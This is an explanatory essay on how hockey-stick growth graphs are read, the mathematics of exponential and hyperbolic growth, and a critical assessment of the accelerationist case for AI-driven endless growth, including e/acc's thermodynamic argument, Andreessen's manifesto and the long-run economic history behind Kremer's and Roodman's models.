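# Accelerationism, endless growth and the hockey-stick argument about AI

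## Growth rates, curves and how a hockey-stick graph is read

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice from one year to the next. Over the last two centuries many countries have reached growth of 2% a year or more, and some economists, technologists and investors now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise the rate again, perhaps tenfold, and to keep output growing for a very long time. That forecast is growth optimism. Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technology, above all AI. Some growth optimists are not accelerationists, and a few want AI slowed down precisely because they expect so much growth from it.

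The argument often starts from the hockey-stick graph, a line that stays almost flat for centuries and then turns steeply upward, like the blade of an ice hockey stick. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe often start from the same graph. Judging how much the graph can support either view takes a few definitions and some mostly easy arithmetic.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. It includes nails, haircuts and yoga lessons but not clean air or home-cooked meals, as *History's income hockey sticks* explains in CORE Econ's free economics textbook. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Economists adjust for inflation when comparing years and for price differences when comparing countries. Dividing GDP by population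 gives GDP per capita, the usual measure of average income. GDP can double while GDP per capita stays the same, as happens when a population doubles and everyone stays as poor as before.

A growth rate is a percentage change, so an economy that goes from 10,000 to 10,200 in a year has grown by 2%. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025 and expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

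Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives the approximate number of years output takes to double, which is about 35 at 2% and 23 at 3%. The rule underestimates doubling times when growth is fast, although CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* teaches that it overestimates them. At 30%, the rule gives 2.3 years, while the exact answer is 2.6. The rule also assumes a constant rate. China's GDP per capita grew by an average of 4.5% a year between 1960 and 2010, which by the rule means doubling about every fifteen and a half years, but the first doubling took 22 years and the second took 13.

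Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "explosive growth" in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would be nearly fourteen times as big after ten years, compared with about a third bigger at 3%.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

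Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, however low, although in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. If y is output and a is a fixed number, exponential growth obeys dy/dt = ay, which means the amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there. The solution is y = y₀e^(at), where y₀ is the starting level, and every doubling takes the same time.

Hyperbolic growth obeys dy/dt = ay², so the percentage growth rate is ay, which rises with y. An economy twice the size grows at twice the percentage rate and takes half as long to double. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5. The infinite sum 40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + … equals 80, so infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. The solution is y = 1/(a(T − t)), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

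The table follows two economies that both start at size 1 and at a growth rate of 1.25% a year.

| Year | Hyperbolic economy | Its growth rate at that moment | Exponential economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25% | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| 60 | 4 | 5% | 2.1 |
| 70 | 8 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 75 | 16 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 79 | 80 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 80 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

The exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart for the first few decades. The hyperbolic curve doubles for the tenth time about four weeks before it becomes infinite, and for the twentieth time about forty minutes before.

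Mathematicians call the date T a singularity. Futurists use the word more loosely for a period of extremely fast change driven by AI, which could happen without anything going to infinity.

The best-known attempt to find a singularity in historical data is *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbolic formula to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They reasoned that other animals compete harder as their numbers grow, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at supporting itself and grow faster still. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, which reached infinity around the end of 2026. The exact day in the title, Friday 13 November, was a joke. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

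The date predicted by the 1960 formula has now passed. For the start of 2023, the formula gives some 47 billion people, but the actual population was about 8 billion. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had since halved. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) tests the historical fit by plotting 1/N against time, where N is population. If growth is hyperbolic, the graph is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The actual values nearly followed such a line from about 1800 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030, but then curved away above it.

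Nothing in a finite world can follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI, Ord (2026) doubts that anybody working on such models expects a real infinity, and defends them by arguing that a model may have a "finite domain of applicability". Exponential models also hold only within limits. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until food and room run short, and then their numbers level off, forming an S-shaped curve. A hyperbola may describe a stretch of history very well, and perhaps some of what comes after, but the formula doesn't determine where that stretch ends.

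Even specialists mix up the two kinds of growth. Roodman fitted a curve closely related to the hyperbola to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Extrapolated, the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and infinity in 2047. In *To Infinity and Beyond!*, which argues that endless growth is a fairy tale, the economist Naudé (2026) quotes those figures as the result of steady growth at 2% a year. At that rate, Roodman's $74 trillion for 2019 would grow to about $105 trillion in 2037 and $126 trillion in 2046.

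### The bend that moves

A hyperbola looks like a hockey stick. Unfortunately for anyone who argues from the look, so does a plain exponential.

An economy that grows at a constant 2% a year for 500 years increases its output about 20,000-fold. On a graph with a linear scale, each centimetre of height represents the same amount of output. If the graph is ten centimetres tall, the line rises less than a millimetre in the first 250 years. About 86% of the total rise comes in the last century, and half comes in the last 35 years. The graph therefore seems to show a change around year 400, even though the growth rate is the same throughout.

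Nothing happened at year 400 to cause the apparent takeoff. The bend appears near the right-hand edge wherever the graph ends. If the graph is cut off at year 400 and rescaled, the line looks flat until about year 300 and then shoots up, with 86% of the rise again in the last hundred years. If the graph is extended to year 600, year 400 falls in the flat part.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has written that exponential growth turns explosive beyond the "knee" of the curve. A blog post replying to Kurzweil, *Singularity is near* (2005), objects that exponential curves have no knees, because the apparent knee moves when the curve is replotted at another scale. Another post, *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth*, makes the point by charting one exponential in separate twenty-year windows between 2000 and 2100. Every chart has the same shape, which changes only if the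 length of the window changes. At 2% growth a year, a twenty-year chart looks almost like a straight line, while a 500-year chart looks like a hockey stick.

The remedy is a logarithmic scale, which CORE Econ calls a ratio scale. Each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Equal distances up the axis then represent equal percentage changes, and a steeper line means faster growth. The 500-year economy becomes a straight line. If a line still curves upward on this scale, its growth rate has risen.

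A logarithmic scale can also show that a growth rate is falling, even when the curve bends upward on an ordinary scale. The curve y = x² is an example. From x = 1, each whole-number step multiplies y by 4, then by 2.25, then by 1.78, as the worked example in the University of Maryland's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* (2007) shows. Because the growth rate falls at every step, the curve flattens on a logarithmic scale.

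Davidson notes that on a logarithmic scale, GWP over the last two thousand years curves upward, while US GDP per capita since 1870 is close to a straight line, growing at about 2% a year. A graph can also show two straight stretches joined by a single bend, where growth moved once from one steady rate to a higher one. Growth did accelerate in that case, but a single bend is a much weaker reason to expect further acceleration than a line that has steepened throughout.

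### Kinds of faster-than-exponential growth

Even if the line keeps steepening on a logarithmic scale, that does not mean it follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity. Ord's August 2026 paper is largely about why.

Economists usually write the growth of some quantity A as dA/dt = kA^r. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and slower when r is below 1. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, so every faster-than-exponential curve in this family has a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from using powers of A. If dA/dt = A log(A) instead, the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, yet A stays finite at every date. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially.

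If A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level to infinity shows whether the growth has a singularity. If the total is finite, as it is for f(A) = A², A reaches infinity at a finite date, and Ord calls the growth singular. If the total is infinite, as it is for f(A) = A log(A), the growth may be faster than any exponential, but A stays finite at every date.

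In theory, only a narrow range of growth lies between exponential and singular, and Ord grants that a small change in the returns to research could move a process out of that range. The range is wider in practice because real feedback loops take time. A feedback loop is a process whose result speeds the process up, as when better AI does research that yields still better AI. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If a trip can never take less than, say, a month, only finitely many trips fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains become. A rule that gives hyperbolic growth when it acts continuously gives only doubly exponential growth when it acts in equal time steps.

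Ord proves that such a loop produces a singularity exactly when its generation times add up to a finite total and its gains add up to an infinite one. A toy model that Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist writing in 1985, meets both conditions. AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can shrink towards zero, since training a model or developing a new way to make chips takes some minimum time. If the generation time reaches a minimum while each trip around the loop still multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before, and levels off later as it nears some ceiling.

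Rising growth rates don't by themselves show that a curve is hyperbolic, though many readers would take them that way. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued indefinitely, it would grow as about e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That curve stays finite at every date, whereas a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. Without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a limited period can't show which kind it is, because the answer depends on the whole curve. Historical fits have a similar weakness. Yakovenko describes an earlier analysis, by Johansen and Sornette, that tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. All three dates fit the data with only modest changes to the exponent.

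Growth can be very fast without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research run ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Three questions for any such graph

How to read a hockey-stick graph depends first on what its vertical axis measures. GWP can rise because there are more people, even if nobody is richer. Measures of AI are even harder to interpret. The same progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual scale for players' strength, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord also gives the example of a machine's average time between failures, which becomes infinite once the machine stops making mistakes at one kind of task, even though its ability is still finite.

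If the graph's vertical scale is linear, the bend alone is no evidence of acceleration, and the graph needs redrawing on a logarithmic scale before anyone argues from it. The time axis also affects the curve's shape. One of Roodman's graphs spaces the years by their distance from 2047, and on it twelve thousand years of gross world product fall close to a straight line. But the 2047 date comes from fitting the same data, so the straightness is not independent evidence for it.

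The last question is what mechanism would continue the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that more people meant better technology, which in turn meant more people. This loop failed when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Growth optimists propose a new version, with AI systems in place of the extra people. For a trend with no known mechanism, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve) offers a default guess that it will last about as long again as it already has. That is reasonable when nothing else is known about the trend, but it works poorly for hyperbolas. In 1960, the population curve had held since about 1700, so the guess would have extended it past 2200, long after the date at which the formula gives an infinite population.

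## The accelerationist case for growth without end

Accelerationists propose mechanisms that would keep the curve rising, and most of them appear in two short texts. One traces growth to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, while the other argues from fairly ordinary economics. Both recommend speeding up AI, but a reader can accept the economic argument without accepting the one from physics.

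### From physics to markets

Four pseudonymous writers launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, online in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI very seriously. That July, Beff Jezos and a co-founder called bayeslord set out the theory in bullet points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google.

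The argument begins with the origin of life. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. The physicist Jeremy England calls this process dissipative adaptation. Using up free energy produces entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can do no more work. Jezos takes England to have shown that futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more probable than others. On this view, life replicates because more copies of a living thing capture more free energy, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence is a faster version, because an animal that can spot patterns finds new food within its own lifetime, while evolution needs many generations.

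Jezos then extends the argument to the economy. He treats states, companies and other groups as "meta-organisms", which compete for resources under capitalism. Resources flow to the groups most useful to civilisation, so Jezos concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence, one that finds usable energy and uses it to maintain and enlarge civilisation. Such a system needs variety to select from. Jezos cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. He argues that regulation reduces variety, and that regulators have only crude models of a chaotic system and poor information about it, so they should leave markets to find the uses of a new technology.

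Accelerationists think people should help the process along. Their stated aim is to follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations, and they expect the process to end in a "technocapital singularity". They use "singularity" loosely, since their theory has no growth equation. The growth need not be for humans. Jezos professes no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move into other materials to spread to the stars, since most free energy lies beyond the solar system. Jezos tells people who fear being replaced that humans would never have evolved if every earlier species had feared its successors.

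### What dissipative adaptation predicts

England's theory is real physics, but its subject is much narrower than the universe. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a collection of particles that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, while an outside force that changes over time does work on it. A dish of chemicals in a warm bath would do, if somebody kept shaking it. They ask which of two outcomes, A or B, is more likely after a given time from the same starting state. Simplified a little, their answer is

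ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome. R is the chance of making the trip in reverse, which is higher when fewer barriers separate the outcome from the start. Ψ is the average heat that the system gives off on the way, divided by temperature, and Φ rises with the variation in that heat from one trip to another.

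An outcome is more likely if it is disordered, if it is easy to reach, and if forming it reliably releases a lot of heat. Only the last condition resembles the e/acc claim, and it holds with everything else equal. That is far from true of a living cell, whose atoms are extraordinarily ordered, so the disorder term, Ω, counts heavily against it.

In the paper's simplest example, a particle sits between two positions, with equal barriers to its left and right. An outside force makes the left-hand position and its barrier rise and fall together, so returning to the middle is equally hard from either side. If the barriers are ten times as high as the typical energy of thermal jostling, the particle is about 150 times as likely to jump left as right at the best moment in each cycle, and the leftward jump gives off extra heat. In another example, the particle has two routes to the same place, and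 the force drives them out of step. The average heat is then zero, and stronger driving makes the heat more variable and the jump less likely. Perunov and colleagues conclude that dissipation goes with a lasting drift in one direction "sometimes, but not always". They offer what they call a plausibility argument for systems with many particles.

*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022), a friendly introduction to this work, describes its link to actual physical systems as still somewhat controversial. The equations imply that a path that absorbs work is more likely than the same path run backwards. Jezos needs it to be more likely than a different path from the same start, which the equations don't imply. Simulations of toy chemical mixtures have also given mixed results. In one, the frequency of the driving force determined the frequency at which the mixture came to resonate,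 much as the theory suggests. In another, which Marsh cites from Kachman, Owen and England, the mixture absorbed a lot of work while changing, then settled into states that absorbed less than earlier ones.

The general idea has some support. In the simple reaction networks studied in *Dissipation-driven selection in non-equilibrium chemical networks* (2019), a temperature difference makes the states on the fastest reaction pathways the most common. But physicists have looked for a universal rule of this kind before. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023), a review, describes how Ilya Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff proposed a stability criterion based on entropy production for systems far from equilibrium, and how a counterexample refuted it.

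More dissipation also doesn't generally make living things work better. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) models kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and uses the molecule ATP as fuel. Across ATP concentrations from 1 to 10 millimolar, the motor was most efficient at about 3.5. Beyond that, more ATP increased dissipation and worsened performance. The paper's model of a daily body clock also kept time most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation.

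Extending the theory from a dish of chemicals to the cosmos is a bigger problem than any of these. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and then checks where its assumptions hold. The theory requires something outside the system to do work on it. The Sun does this for the Earth, but as far as anyone knows, nothing does it for the universe as a whole. The theory therefore doesn't apply to the universe, and ordinary thermodynamics predicts that it will slowly become cold and uniform.

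Even on Earth, where the assumptions do hold, they determine very little. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on bare rock or passes through a tree and everything that feeds on the tree. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it takes in roughly the same total amount of sunlight, yet it has no life. Life can change how much light a planet reflects, but the size and direction of that change depend on biological details that aren't in the equation. Predicting whether a planet will produce life still requires studying its chemistry.

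If entropy were the goal, life would also be a poor way to pursue it. Black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars. By the same post's estimate, throwing a bacterial colony's food into any realistic black hole produces more entropy than letting the bacteria grow on it, however long they keep dividing.

### Whether an "ought" follows

Even if the physics did show that nature favours ever-larger civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should want them. A reader commenting on the e/acc notes imagines a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil, and who explains the nitrogen cycle to her instead. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle, but nobody would think that a reason to withhold treatment.

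In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes another e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, it doesn't need anyone's help, and there is no need to oppose regulators, who can't stop it either. An accelerationist can answer that the direction is fixed and people control only the speed. That is coherent, but the case for acceleration then needs a reason to prefer sooner to later, which thermodynamics doesn't provide.

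The e/acc side has better replies than these, one of which is that entropy was never the goal. Verdon has answered the black-hole type of objection by saying that e/acc wants to capture free energy. The wording of the notes partly supports him, since they begin with matter turning free energy into entropy and end with civilisation turning it into "utility". Throwing everything into a black hole would clearly defeat the aim of producing utility. But England's equation has a term for heat and none for utility, so this reply defends the goal by giving up the physics that was supposed to support it.

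A more promising reply makes the "ought" conditional. If you want life and intelligence to last, then you should want them to adapt, find new sources of energy and leave the planet. Jezos argues this way at several points, and the logic is valid. But the value now comes from the person who holds it, and the case for acceleration depends on whether building AI faster makes life and intelligence more likely to last. Many people who want to slow AI down also want life and intelligence to last, but they think building AI faster makes that less likely.

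Selection doesn't settle that disagreement. Jezos expects higher forms of intelligence to outcompete lower ones, and conscious machines to outcompete unconscious "zombies", so that whatever inherits the universe will be worth having. But competition favours whatever spreads, and nobody has shown that consciousness helps an AI system spread. A commenter on *on the debate between jezos and leahy*, a write-up of Jezos's debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, adds that the thing most inclined towards growth is usually called cancer, which tends to kill its host. According to another viewer's notes, *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Jezos granted in that debate that some technologies should possibly be banned. Once he allows that, he can't settle the matter by appealing to the will of the universe, and each technology needs an argument about its own harms and benefits.

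### The argument from economics

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes his case without this physics. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) opens with a passage by the writer Marian Tupy that describes a hockey-stick pattern of growth. Tupy writes that humans have existed for 300,000 years and spent the first 290,000 foraging. Even after farming began, progress was so slow that a Sumerian from 4000 BC would have found the England of the Norman Conquest quite familiar. Then, in the eighteenth century, many people's standard of living rose sharply.

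That is broadly right as a description of living standards, but the curve has only one bend, which is weak evidence of further acceleration. Andreessen needs an argument about causes to support the claim of endless growth.

Andreessen lists three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Rich countries are losing population, and the use of resources has sharp limits. That leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". James Pethokoukis, a writer on economic policy, defends this as textbook economics in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. The textbook reasoning is that equipment has diminishing returns. A second computer helps an office worker less than the first did, and a tenth hardly at all, so a country can't keep getting richer just by adding more of the same equipment. It needs better equipment and better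 methods.

Pethokoukis is right that this argument is standard, but Andreessen concludes more from it than it supports. It shows by elimination that if growth per person continues forever, technology must drive it. It can't show whether technology can keep improving forever, or at what rate.

Andreessen expects a feedback loop he calls the techno-capital machine to keep technology improving. New technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. Entrepreneurs invent things for them to buy, and the best ideas combine into better ones. Andreessen adds Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that each advance speeds up the next. In his account, AI makes the loop much stronger because it turns intelligence into something people can manufacture. More intelligence helps people find new energy, which runs more machines, and Andreessen wants to drive both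 intelligence and energy "to infinity", until physical goods cost as little as pencils. One intermediate goal is to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000.

This is the part of the Manifesto closest to the models that growth economists use, but it omits the number that matters most in those models, the gain from each trip around the loop relative to the gain from the previous trip. The Manifesto treats perpetual growth and accelerating growth as the same claim, but if each trip yields less than the last and takes as long, growth slows down even though the loop never stops.

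Andreessen takes from the economist Milton Friedman the idea that human wants are infinite, and infers that demand is infinite and that the number of jobs can grow forever. If wants really have no limit, that rules out another way for growth to stop, which is everyone having enough, but every limit on supply remains. The inference about jobs also assumes that employers will keep hiring people, at wages worth having, even when machines could do the work.

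The Manifesto also brings back the loop between population and technology that von Foerster and colleagues proposed, and Andreessen thinks the world's population could quite easily reach 50 billion. Yet he earlier set population aside as a source of growth because developed societies are shrinking, and the Manifesto doesn't explain why still greater abundance would reverse that trend.

Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He lists sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and concern about existential risk among the names for a campaign against technology. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, wants much the same abundance but argues that these concerns could help people choose the path to it. Pethokoukis agrees with nearly all of the economics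 and gives government a big role in funding basic research. Neither policy position requires any change to the growth argument.

### Where the movement came from and where it went

Andreessen acknowledges taking the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who led a collective at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land had read the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wondered in 1972 whether the revolutionary path might be to push market forces further. Land described capitalism as an autonomous process that uses humans to build artificial intelligence and then dispenses with them. Andreessen adopted the term but reversed the relationship between the machine and humans, insisting that "it serves us".

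Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who argues that Land's ideas diverge radically from today's accelerationism. XG (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, dismisses e/acc as market optimism under a new name. That description fits Andreessen better than Jezos, whose indifference to whether intelligence stays human is much closer to Land's. Other forms of accelerationism have even less to do with growth forecasts. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted the left to use automation to move beyond capitalism, and some far-right extremists use the word for violence meant to cause social collapse.

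E/acc was most visible in late 2023. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among its backers, and DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes a party where the musician Grimes played under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". By 2026, according to *the slow death of the accelerationist* (2026), the movement was mostly dead, because once everybody agreed that AI mattered, believing in it no longer made anyone special. A commenter there suggests that it faded because it had won. In *what is up with eacc* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that it ever had many members or a shared worldview, and suspects that journalists kept it going because they needed a colourful opponent for AI safety.

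The movement's shrinking membership is a poor reason to ignore its argument. Verdon still defends it, including the physics, which he discusses in a segment of a July 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold. The ideas have also outlasted the label. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, a hostile account, Maréchal (2026) finds that the belief that companies must build superhuman AI as fast as possible underlies SpaceX's pitch to investors, and complains that such beliefs have spread beyond the fringes of the industry.

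### The case in five premises

Without the thermodynamics, and with its gaps filled in as charitably as possible, the case goes like this:

1. Growth has accelerated before, so today's rate is not a law of nature.
2. AI can make it accelerate again, by doing the work, and above all the research, that people do now.
3. No bottleneck or physical limit will stop it soon.
4. Growth makes people better off.
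5. The gains outweigh the dangers.

The first three premises are the growth optimist's forecast. Premise 1 is evidence for premise 2 but not strictly necessary, since AI could do something to the economy that no earlier technology did. Premise 3 is limited to "soon", whereas Andreessen says "forever". This limit makes the premise far easier to defend and barely weakens the argument. Twenty years of growth at 30% would make the world economy 190 times as big, even if growth then stopped for good.

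Someone can accept the whole forecast and still draw a different conclusion about policy. In 2026 the magazine Worth reported on a San Francisco conference where Kurzweil and former US vice president Al Gore both spoke about the rise of AI. Gore called AI the most consequential technology ever developed, and even cited Prigogine's physics of self-organisation to explain what was happening inside the models. Kurzweil expects the benefits to overcome the harms, while Gore wants public decisions about what to scale up and a plan for the workers who lose out. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe often accept premises 1 to 3 as well, but they think fast growth leaves less time to make AI safe.

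Conversely, some e/acc supporters oppose slowing AI down without believing the growth forecast. Grace notes that they seem to expect AI to be unimpressive or slow to develop, and to think it safe for that reason.

Premises 4 and 5 introduce values and risks, but all five premises together don't quite establish accelerationism. If the gains outweigh the dangers, AI is worth building, but it could still be better to build it more slowly if a delay of a few years removed much of the danger and postponed only a small part of the gains. To justify opposing any slowdown, an accelerationist has to compare building AI faster with building it more slowly. Andreessen does this in a couple of sentences, where he counts the deaths that earlier AI would have prevented and leaves out any that it might cause.

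## What long-run economic history shows

The first premise of the accelerationist case is that growth has sped up before, which almost nobody disputes. World output took roughly a thousand years to double in antiquity, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. The disagreement is over whether growth has sped up continuously or in a few sudden jumps. Ten thousand years of continuous acceleration would give some reason to expect more, whereas two or three jumps would give little idea of when another might come. It is hard to tell which pattern is right because there are hardly any good figures for the distant past.

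### Where the figures come from

Most estimates of world output before the twentieth century derive from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, who produced figures for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and more recent years. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long extended the series back to one million BCE.

De Long had estimates of ancient populations but none of ancient incomes, so he derived the incomes from the populations. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, average income rose with population growth, by about $1,165 per person for each extra percentage point. De Long applied the same relationship to prehistory. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) doubts that a pattern from the period when people were escaping subsistence holds for the periods when nearly everyone lived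 at it. The method's results also match Maddison's later estimates poorly. Maddison estimates that average income fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gives a large rise in the first thousand years and almost none in the next five hundred.

Roodman's own series multiplies population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE, it multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars, to get $1.6 billion. The populations before 1500 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The series has 21 dates from 10,000 BCE to 1400. Maddison supplies an income for two of them, the subsistence figure covers the earliest, and Roodman filled in the other 18 by assuming that income rose and fell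 with population. That assumption must sometimes be wrong. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in the series world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because the people who make them copy and adjust each other's figures. A database that climate modellers use gives a margin of error of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

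The table gives average annual growth rates calculated from Roodman's series.

| Period | World output | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.00% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
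| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Growth accelerated after 1820 even if the ancient figures are badly wrong. If world output in the year 1 was half or twice the figure in the series, average growth from then until 1820 was still only 0.09% to 0.16% a year. But such errors could easily change which periods before 1500 grew faster than others, and the claim of ten thousand years of continuous acceleration depends on that order. Even taken at face value, the figures include a thousand years in which growth was slower than in the previous five thousand.

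Before 1820, nearly all economic growth was population growth. Explaining the early acceleration therefore requires explaining why population grew faster as it got bigger.

### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It starts from the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A field feeds a limited number of people, but a better way of ploughing can spread to every field in the world.

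A simple version of the model has three steps. Output is Y = AP^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population, and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so twice as many people on the same land grow less than twice as much food. Next comes the assumption of Thomas Malthus that people multiply until income per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology then ends up supporting more people at the same standard of living, and population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology. Finally, every person has the same chance of inventing something useful, so technology grows at a rate gP, where g is a constant. Putting the steps together gives

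population growth rate = gP/(1 − α).

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This relationship produces the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to population data in 1960, and it now has an economic explanation.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population. He also compared societies that had no possible technological contact with one another. Those that started with more people went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is in principle the more persuasive test because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single curve, but there are only a handful of such societies.

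### Roodman's curve

Kremer's equation leaves no room for plagues, wars or luck. Roodman added them. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is gross world product, s and δ are constants, and δ allows for wear and forgetting. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, it follows the plain hyperbola, and any B above 0 still sends output to infinity at a finite date. Shocks feed into later growth, so an epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything built on it. Roodman borrowed the mathematics for this from the theory of pricing financial options.

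The preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This means each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Projecting from 2019, the model gives 2047 as the median date for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Other choices of data move the median to between 2041 and 2073. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

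Roodman thinks output could become enormous but doesn't expect it to become infinite, because the time new ideas take to spread is enough to rule that out. Adding a natural resource that the economy uses up turns the simulated explosion into a collapse. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up, crash or do both.

The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. When Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its projections, while all four observations from 1990 onwards were low relative to its projections. At 2019 output, the fitted formula gives growth of about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. The median projected date was 2031 when Roodman ended the series in 2000, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047.

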